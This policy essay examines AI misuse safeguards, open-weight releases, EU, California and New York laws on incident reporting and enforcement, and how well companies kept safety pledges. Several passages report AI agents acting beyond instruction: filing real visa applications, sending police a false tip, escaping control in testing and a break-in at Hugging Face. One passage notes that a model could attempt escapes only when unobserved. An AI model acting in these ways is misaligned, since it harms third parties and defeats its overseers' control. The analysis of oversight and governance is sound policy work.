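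A safeguard that an attacker can eventually beat may still prevent considerable harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues turn this idea into a method in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*. Their hypothetical developer hires testers to attack the safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes to evade them, and uses that estimate in a model of uplift to calculate the remaining risk. The reliability of the result depends on assumptions about how many attackers there are and how soon they would give up, which developers know much less about than their own software.

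The burden on legitimate users is uneven. A large security company can assign someone to the paperwork, but a student or an amateur who looks for software flaws at weekends may have no employer to vouch for them. People in countries whose records a provider cannot easily check may be shut out. Journalists and dissidents may have good reasons not to give their names. Banks have often dropped customers who cost more to check than their business was worth, and AI providers would be tempted to do the same.

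Attackers can also look for the provider with the weakest checks. Microsoft therefore wants governments to agree on a common baseline, including shared triggers for closer investigation and minimum record-keeping standards. It also wants providers to keep monitoring accounts for signs that someone has taken over a customer's account or is evading the rules, since a check at sign-up cannot show who will use the account later.

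### What survives a download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers, account checks or usage limits. A company that hosts the model for others can add its own controls, but an attacker will choose a host without them, or rent computers and run the model themselves.

Refusal training stays in a model's parameters after release, but further training on a small dataset can break it, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* notes. Users may also weaken it by accident. *Deep Ignorance* found that harmless additional training eroded some protections added after pre-training, but did not increase the knowledge of dangerous biology in models trained on filtered data.

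Removing hazardous material from the training data matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. On a hosted service, it is one of several safeguards, and the developer can repair the others. After a download, it may be the only safeguard left, and to undo it, an attacker must find the missing material and train the model on it. Finding and recognising good material may be the hard part for the groups that most need a model's help. The protection is weaker against a well-funded state, which has its own experts. It is also weaker if the attacker can give the model the relevant papers to consult, which monitoring might have caught on a hosted service. *Deep Ignorance* got its strongest results by combining filtering with other protections built into the model.

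### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried removing training data for a far larger model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot left out material related to cyberattacks because it did not want the open release to extend what freely available models could do. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

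Moonshot's cuts probably did little to reduce the danger to the public. They doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the uncut version had scored 57 percentage points higher than K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points. An attacker who moved from K3 to the released K3.1 Pro still got a much better hacking tool. Another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who found K3.1 Pro too limited could have switched to that model.

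One likely reason is that the cuts came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with a great deal of additional training, so it probably retained whatever K3 had learned about hacking in its original pre-training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were never trained on the dangerous material. Another reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a demanding test of coding agents, and a model that good at software can work out many attacks without having been trained on any.

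The jump from K3 also shows that further training can make the results of a pre-release evaluation out of date. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 in July and reported the results in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. Its safeguards did not block any of that work, however. Three months later, Moonshot had made K3 much better at cyberattacks through further training. That took far more computing power than a criminal gang is likely to have, but another company or a state could do the same with published weights.

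### How far open models lag

If closed models are well ahead of open ones, their safeguards delay general access to the most dangerous abilities. AISI measures this delay by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months for cyber abilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier estimated four to eight months for AI abilities more generally.

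AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months later, in November. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held, but that openly available models had become more capable in absolute terms. It recorded no refusals from K3.1 Pro.

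For cyberattacks, then, the safeguards on a closed model give defenders roughly half a year before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and without safeguards. Microsoft proposes that governments and industry use that time to repair software and strengthen critical infrastructure, so that attacks are less effective when the ability spreads.

The estimate is also a limited guide to policy. Open models can match closed ones at a particular skill even if they lag on average, and the gap could close suddenly if a developer released the weights of its best model or someone stole a closed model's weights.

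### Openness and limits on release

Open-weight models have benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. AISI mentions private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research. A hospital, for example, can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. *Deep Ignorance* could compare attacks on its filtered models only because it had full access to their parameters.

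Openness also reduces dependence on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. The security engineer Eric Rescorla, writing as ekr (2026), argues that anyone who uses a hosted model has to trust the provider with their data and with the quality of the model's answers. Downloading a model removes part of that risk, but the model may still behave maliciously if an untrusted developer trained it. He therefore wants trusted developers to offer open-weight models as well as hosted ones. In June 2026, for example, foreign customers lost access to Fable 5, a hosted model, because of American restrictions. They had no say in that decision, which could not have taken away a model they had already downloaded.

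*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* warns that a government can use the techniques that remove weapons knowledge from a model to remove knowledge of a massacre or an opposition party. Users can train political refusals out of an open-weight model, much as attackers can train out safety refusals. Filtering the training data is the safeguard that is hardest to undo after a model is downloaded, and it would also be the most durable method of censorship, because users would find it harder to restore history that the developer had filtered out.

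Those who favour limits on releasing models point out that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, as only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind them in safety. CFG's *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers of openness based on a model's demonstrated safety and particular risks. Developers could share a capable model under suitable conditions but would restrict or withhold it if there were a credible threat of misuse.

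Such limits are hard to apply across borders. The British and American institutes published their findings on K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and neither had the power to delay the release. If only Western governments restricted open models, users who wanted one would turn to Chinese developers, and the supply of trusted alternatives that Rescorla hopes for would shrink. Withholding a model achieves the most when it would be the first open model to reach a new level of ability, and little when an equally dangerous one is already available.

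The evidence so far supports stricter conditions for biology than for hacking. Removing dangerous biology from training data barely affects most users, and the protection seems to last, at least in small models. Requiring this removal before an open release would preserve most of the benefits of openness. In cybersecurity, Moonshot's cuts made only a modest difference, and deeper ones would also deprive defenders of useful skills. The case is stronger for delaying the release of any model that would set a new high for open-weight hacking ability, and using the delay to repair the software it could be used to attack.

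## Audits, incident reports and the power to stop a model

A rule that makes developers delay a dangerous release, or remove hazardous biology from their training data, is enforceable only if someone outside the company can detect a violation and make the company comply. Outsiders can learn of violations through audits, incident reports and employees who speak up. To force compliance, they need fines, lawsuits or an order to stop.

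### Three laws compared

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out procedures and deadlines for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

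The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this but takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

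| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes; fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Reports go to | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| First incident report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm (code) | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
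| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Outside checks | Outside evaluators, with exceptions (code) | Not required | Not required |
| Regulator's access to the model | Commission can demand documents and test the model | None in the act | None in the act |
| Power to stop a model | Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | None in the act | None based on danger |

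For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe and about $1 million per violation in California, although fines for several violations would add up. Smaller developers that train a frontier model also have to report incidents in both states, but the penalty clauses cover only large developers.

### Who checks the company's claims

Unlike an evaluation, which tests a model, an audit checks whether the company did what it said it would. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the California bill would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol and sent the attorney general a high-level summary. Legislators removed this requirement, and the enacted law only makes large developers describe how they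 use third parties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final text also leaves out audits that earlier drafts contained.

Even the audit that California dropped had weaknesses. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who is too strict. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. An auditor who checks a company against its own protocol also has to pass a company that follows a weak one.

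The payment problem is the easier one to fix, because a regulator can appoint the auditor and bill the developer. New York already has a way to collect the money, since large developers will share the running costs of its new office. The European code lets developers choose their outside evaluators, but the Commission can also appoint its own independent experts and give them access to the model, including its source code.

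*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing resident federal examiners at AI companies. Precedents include bank supervision and the Defense Contract Management Agency, whose staff work in the factories of the Pentagon's suppliers. The plan limits the examiners to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions. That limit would be hard to observe, because a business decision, such as when to launch a model, may also create a security risk. Examiners who work with the same engineers for years may start to share their view of what is safe, which is a reason to rotate examiners. The plan is vague about what follows a bad finding. It describes penalties for companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, but does not say that examiners could halt a civilian release.

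A rule is easier to audit when it concerns something measurable. If a company may let only 20 named employees copy a model's weights, an auditor can compare the access logs with the list. Martin and Kelly argue for verifiable constraints on frontier developers in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026).

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. A Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, *Trust but Verify* (2026), explains that under this approach companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. So far the law has produced more disclosure than checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without a strong requirement for third-party verification, California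 may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right, because a company can break its own framework without outsiders noticing.

### What companies have to report

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: death or injury from unauthorized access to a model's weights, death or injury from a developer losing control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

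"Catastrophic" here means that a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model that evades control, gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight".

On a plain reading, SB 53 doesn't count a cyberattack in which a gang directs the model, however much damage it does, because the gang is supervising the model. Nor does it count fraud by someone who uses a model to write convincing letters. The law therefore deals better with weapons and runaway models than with the crimes people most often commit with AI.

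The EU defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, a breach of fundamental-rights law, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The EU's code of practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

American federal agencies have concentrated on models that escape their operators' control. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form failed to load. Days after Anthropic disclosed this in October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's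 controls. The guidance also covers near-misses, and asks developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause before restarting a system. Actions directed by an attacker don't count as control incidents. A White House task force is looking at a wider range of events, including jailbreaks, and has put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process for reporting them.

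### One attack under the European and Californian rules

Norwick, a hypothetical American developer with $20 billion in revenue, has signed the EU code and sells a coding agent large enough to fall under both laws. On 1 March 2027, a criminal gang uses a stolen account to direct the agent in hacking a company that analyses blood samples for hospitals in Bavaria and California. The gang encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom. Hospitals postpone operations for four days, losses reach $40 million, and nobody dies. On 9 March, Norwick's security staff trace the attack to the stolen account.

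The code's shortest deadline, two days, doesn't apply because it covers only serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the laboratory recovered. For a serious cybersecurity breach, Norwick has five days from learning that its model was involved. The AI Office should therefore hear about the attack by 14 March, almost two weeks after it happened. The first report would cover the harm, the known chain of events, and the company's response. Norwick would then send updates at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The later reports might reveal the root cause, for example that the stolen account belonged to a verified customer whom Norwick had exempted from some of its filters. The AI Office could then ask other developers whether they had made the same exemption.

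SB 53 would not require Norwick to report the attack to California, because the gang supervised it, the losses are far below $1 billion, and the model neither escaped nor deceived its developer. The state's Office of Emergency Services might still read about the attack in the news. A member of the public could also report it, but the office doesn't have to review such reports.

If a patient had died because of a late test result, Norwick would still probably not have to report to California, because a single death is reportable there only if it resulted from access to the model's weights or a loss of control. Norwick would have to report if the gang had only named a target and left the agent to work alone, and property losses had passed $1 billion. If it discovered all this on 9 March, it would have until 24 March to tell California and, under New York's 72-hour limit, until 12 March to tell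 New York.

The most worrying case might go unreported everywhere. If Norwick's model gave someone expert-level help with a pathogen, and the police made an arrest before anyone fell ill, there would be no harm to report under the European or Californian definition. The federal guidance on near-misses wouldn't apply either, because a person had directed the model. Yet regulators would want to know about this case more than about most completed frauds. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that new abilities may appear after a model's release and create kinds of incident nobody expected. A duty to report serious attempts would catch some of these before they did damage.

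All of these deadlines also start when the company learns of an incident. In another episode Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026. The company detected it in late September. The police heard in early October and criticised the delay, but most of it came before any reporting deadline would have begun. A company that looks less carefully for misuse gets more time to report it, so reporting deadlines need to come with a duty to monitor.

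### Enforcement so far

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents under test. The suit relies on older law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance. Neither that report nor Boone's Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), mentions SB 53.

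The older laws were probably more useful because the break-in wasn't a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, and SB 53's own remedy is a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The Unfair Competition Law also allows $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 400 misled customers as a violation, one defendant would owe $1 million.

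According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times agents escaped its control during testing, but had made only 27 public. If those numbers are comparable, the public knew of about a third of the escapes. Bonta's office had announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed technical and independent reports. The claims are unproven, and they concern control of agents rather than malicious use. Still, the case illustrates how much a regulator that can demand documents can learn beyond what a company volunteers.

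The European Commission has had little time to build a record, since it gained the power to fine these providers only in August 2026.

### Who can order a stop, and on what evidence

Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model itself. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer that refuses to comply can be fined. These steps suit a slow disagreement over safety better than an attack in progress.

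California considered more forceful rules. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would only have required them to disclose whether they could, according to a California Assembly analysis. SB 53 as enacted contains neither requirement. In New York, a large developer can't legally operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not the model's dangers. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

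The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. A government without such a power may improvise one, as the American government did with Claude Fable 5.

How much evidence an official needs should depend on how long the stop lasts. Say a researcher reports a way around a model's safeguards. A two-week pause would cost the developer and its customers $100 million. If the report is right, criminals would otherwise do $2 billion of damage in those two weeks. The pause is worth ordering if the chance that the report is right is above

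$100 million ÷ $2 billion = 5%.

Withdrawing a model permanently might cost $10 billion and, if the incident report is right, prevent $12 billion of damage. Withdrawal is then justified only if the report is at least 83% likely to be right. A short pause costs less, so a law could let an official order one on weak evidence and require a full evaluation, or a judge's approval, to extend it. This reasoning assumes that the attackers have no equally good model to turn to. If they do, a pause prevents less damage, and the official should have stronger evidence before ordering one. For open-weight models, the official would have to act before release.

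### Liability and whistleblowers

Victims can sometimes sue when regulators take no action, but neither state's law gives them a new right to do so, and New York's expressly rules out private lawsuits for breaches of the act. The hospitals in the Norwick case would have to rely on ordinary negligence law and prove that Norwick's carelessness caused their losses, even though a gang committed the crime. New York also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. In Europe, a revised product-liability directive treats software as a product, which may help injured people, but they still have to show that the software was defective.

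The Commons committee lists inadequate liability and redress as another gap. The American plan for resident examiners identifies a narrower gap in defence, where legal protections written for traditional weapons may shield AI companies when their models fail. Under that plan, companies could face civil liability and penalties if they knowingly concealed serious risks or recklessly ignored warning signs.

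Employees are often the first to know about such warnings. In October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic staff told the Commons committee why they had left over safety concerns. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that committee members put this evidence directly to representatives of four AI companies. The committee's list of gaps includes weak protection for whistleblowers.

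SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections are strong but cover a small group, and an engineer in another department who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

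New York's final act dropped whistleblower protection. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, says a proposed US federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend to former employees and independent contractors. They would only need to reasonably believe that they were reporting a danger or a violation, and could go to members of Congress as well as regulators.

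### Secrecy, candour and the burden on developers

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. They have good reason to, because a detailed account of how someone got past a safeguard would help the next attacker. But the secrecy keeps victims from learning what a company knew, and the public from judging whether the regulator responded. California will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. With so few large developers, readers may guess which company is behind an incident, or the state may remove so much detail that readers learn little from the totals. Regulators could instead publish fuller accounts once the developer has fixed the flaw, as security researchers commonly do with software.

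Companies also have reason to fear being candid about incidents. Hoefer notes that a frank account of what failed and when engineers knew could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the White House task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

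Aviation offers a more careful model. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. Courts can't use the accident board's conclusions in a damages suit, but victims can still use the underlying facts. An AI law could likewise protect a company from punishment for what it reports promptly, while leaving its logs available to people it has harmed. General immunity would remove much of the pressure to prevent incidents.

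Even with better incentives, a fall in the number of reports would be hard to interpret. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, observes that a developer can reduce reportable escapes by training a model not to attempt them, or by teaching it to attempt them only when nobody is watching. Reports of misuse would also fall if a company stopped looking for it.

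Complaints about regulatory burden concern both innovation, as in *Top AI companies call for safety measures while critics warn regulation could* (Revell, 2026), and duplication. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the law as another unique state standard. The two states define a critical safety incident in the same words, but Norwick's lawyers would still need to track two definitions, one American and one European, and at least three deadlines during the same emergency. This is an irritation for a company with $20 billion in revenue. It could be a heavier burden for a developer that has just crossed the computing threshold, although both states exempt smaller firms from publishing a framework.

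Both states also let a developer avoid duplicate reporting by following a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated, provided that the federal reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. New York would still ask for copies of the reports. If a developer chooses this option, failing to meet the federal standards violates state law, even if the federal document is itself voluntary.

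## What AI companies promised governments, and what they did

Parts of the European, Californian and New York laws began as voluntary company promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes developers' own safety frameworks as a foundation for all three. Some company pledges, such as the 2018 Paris Call on security in cyberspace and the 2024 accord on election deepfakes, address one kind of harm. AI developers made their first broad set of pledges in July 2023.

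### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to supporting research on climate change and cancer.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applies its model-specific promises only to models more powerful than any already released. Under a strict reading, a company had promised nothing about a new model slightly less powerful than one a competitor had already released. The September version of the pledges covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. The companies intended the pledges to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's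 executive order on AI, but that did not undo the pledges.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no items, taking each item's wording from the pledges. A company earned a point for an item if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers separately scored every company on every item, 480 decisions in all, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

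The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, or four points, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Pledge | Points available | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Have testers attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk named in the pledge |
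| Share information about risks | 4 | Average 53%; only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government |
| Protect model weights | 3 | Average 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Average 34%; eight companies scored zero |
| Label AI-made audio and images | 4 | Average 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | Every company reported what its models could do |
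| Research risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their safety teams |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |

Companies scored worst on the pledge to secure model weights. This matters a great deal for malicious use, because a thief can use stolen weights as freely as anyone can use an open-weight model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points each out of three. Only Anthropic's documents mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats.

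### What a score from public documents can miss

A zero may mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted but published nothing about it. Only the pledge on public reporting required companies to publish. Companies also have a good reason not to disclose how they guard their weights, because the details could help a thief. But for each of the three security points, at least one company had published enough to earn it, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The 17% average is a better measure of what companies disclosed about their security than of the security itself.

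The scores can also be too generous. The researchers used the companies' own statements, and they gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

Half of the companies did not make audio or image models, yet they received all four points for labelling audio and image content. Those points add 13 percentage points to a company's total. Without them, the average across the remaining decisions falls from 53% to about 50%.

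Pledges with more items also count for more in the scoring. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points and protecting model weights for three, so a company could leave its weights unguarded and still score 90%.

Vague wording also made the promises hard to score. It is hard to say, for instance, what a company must do to "advance privacy". The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, or about one in four. The 53% is therefore a rough measure of how much outsiders could confirm, and it does not mean that companies broke about half of their promises. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* got similar results in 2024 when she asked the seven original signatories what they had done. Six replied, and she found more progress on red-teaming and labelling than on sharing information.

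### Did signing change anything?

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the pledges better. Its two extra months can explain little of the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off.

The scores support that suspicion. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, and those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 and scored 37%, below the September average. Size, money and an existing safety staff may explain the difference between the groups better than the date of signing.

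Signing may have raised the September group's score more than the July group's, even though the July group scored higher. For example, if the July group would have scored 67% without signing and the September group 30%, signing would have added two points to the July group's score and 15 to the September group's. The study has no scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that never signed, which would help to settle this.

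### The Seoul pledges

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework would set thresholds above which a risk became intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

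The British government added more organisations to its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, according to its page for the pledge. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by March 2025. At least ten of the 12 had done so by the time the summit closed. Several of those ten published theirs in the final week or so, and xAI published only a draft.

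Six signatories had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. So 60% of the signatories clearly did what they had promised, roughly on time, a respectable result for a pledge without penalties. The omissions matter, though, because several of these companies release open-weight models.

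A count of companies with frameworks today would be weaker evidence about the pledge, because a company that has adopted one since March 2025 may be obeying California's law or following the EU's code of practice, which Mistral signed that year.

A company can also meet the Seoul deadline by publishing a weak framework, such as one with a threshold so loose that no model will ever cross it. METR does not endorse the documents on its list, and it refers readers to an article from the Federation of American Scientists that criticises vague thresholds and insufficiently cautious safeguards.

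The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade companies' wider safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D-minus. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of extremely capable AI. The grades depend on the experts' judgment of good practice, which is a harsher test than whether a company kept its word. Two of the companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had never signed the Seoul pledge.

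### Late and missing safety reports

Disputes over compliance have mostly concerned individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short initial safety document for it about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and documentation would follow when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments.

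OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies its models, saying it was not a frontier model. That would put the model outside the Seoul commitments, which cover only frontier models. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a report and published one about six weeks later. In the meantime, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but outsiders had no results to examine.

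Whether any of this broke a promise is debatable. The White House pledge called for reports on "significant" new releases but set no deadline. The Seoul pledge called for public transparency, except where information was commercially sensitive or would increase risk. A report published six weeks after a model's release still meets a pledge with no deadline, but it does little to help anyone deciding whether to use the model during those weeks. California has since closed this gap by requiring developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its launch.

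### Early access for Britain's institute

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. The wording left room for dispute about whether officials would see models before the public did. Early access suggests they would, but a company could grant priority access after launch.

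In April 2024 *Politico* reported that most of the leading developers were still not letting Britain's institute test models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the outlet this was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country. Both objections have some merit, since a developer often finishes a model only days before launch, and several governments repeating the same tests would waste scarce staff.

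Access did improve. The British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, and published the results in November and December 2024. This suggests that the practical obstacles could be overcome, at least for some models.

The argument arose again over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied to the parliamentarians that the British institute was among the model's testers. The Seoul pledge requires a company to explain how, "if at all", it involves outsiders such as governments, so a company can keep that promise by saying that it involved nobody. The pledge also does not rule out testing after launch.

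### How a pledge changes after signature

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The policy set safety levels, each with protections that had to be ready before the company's models became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

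Anthropic revised the policy several times. In May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for the new model to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

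Anthropic's main reason for replacing the pause was competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also said that the industry had not reached the agreement on risks it had hoped for. In place of the pause, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review of those reports, along with recommendations for the whole industry.

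Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some conclude that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Others ask why any company should make such commitments if Anthropic could not keep them.

The competitive argument is reasonable for malicious use, since criminals can switch to a rival's model. But Anthropic already had strong rivals when it promised to pause in 2023, so competition should not have surprised it. The pause was also meant for when stopping would be expensive. If a company can remove the promise as that time approaches, outsiders have little reason to rely on it.

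The change also fits badly with the Seoul pledge, in which Anthropic promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. It may not formally breach the pledge, because each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. OpenAI's framework is similarly flexible, with its exception for rivals' releases.

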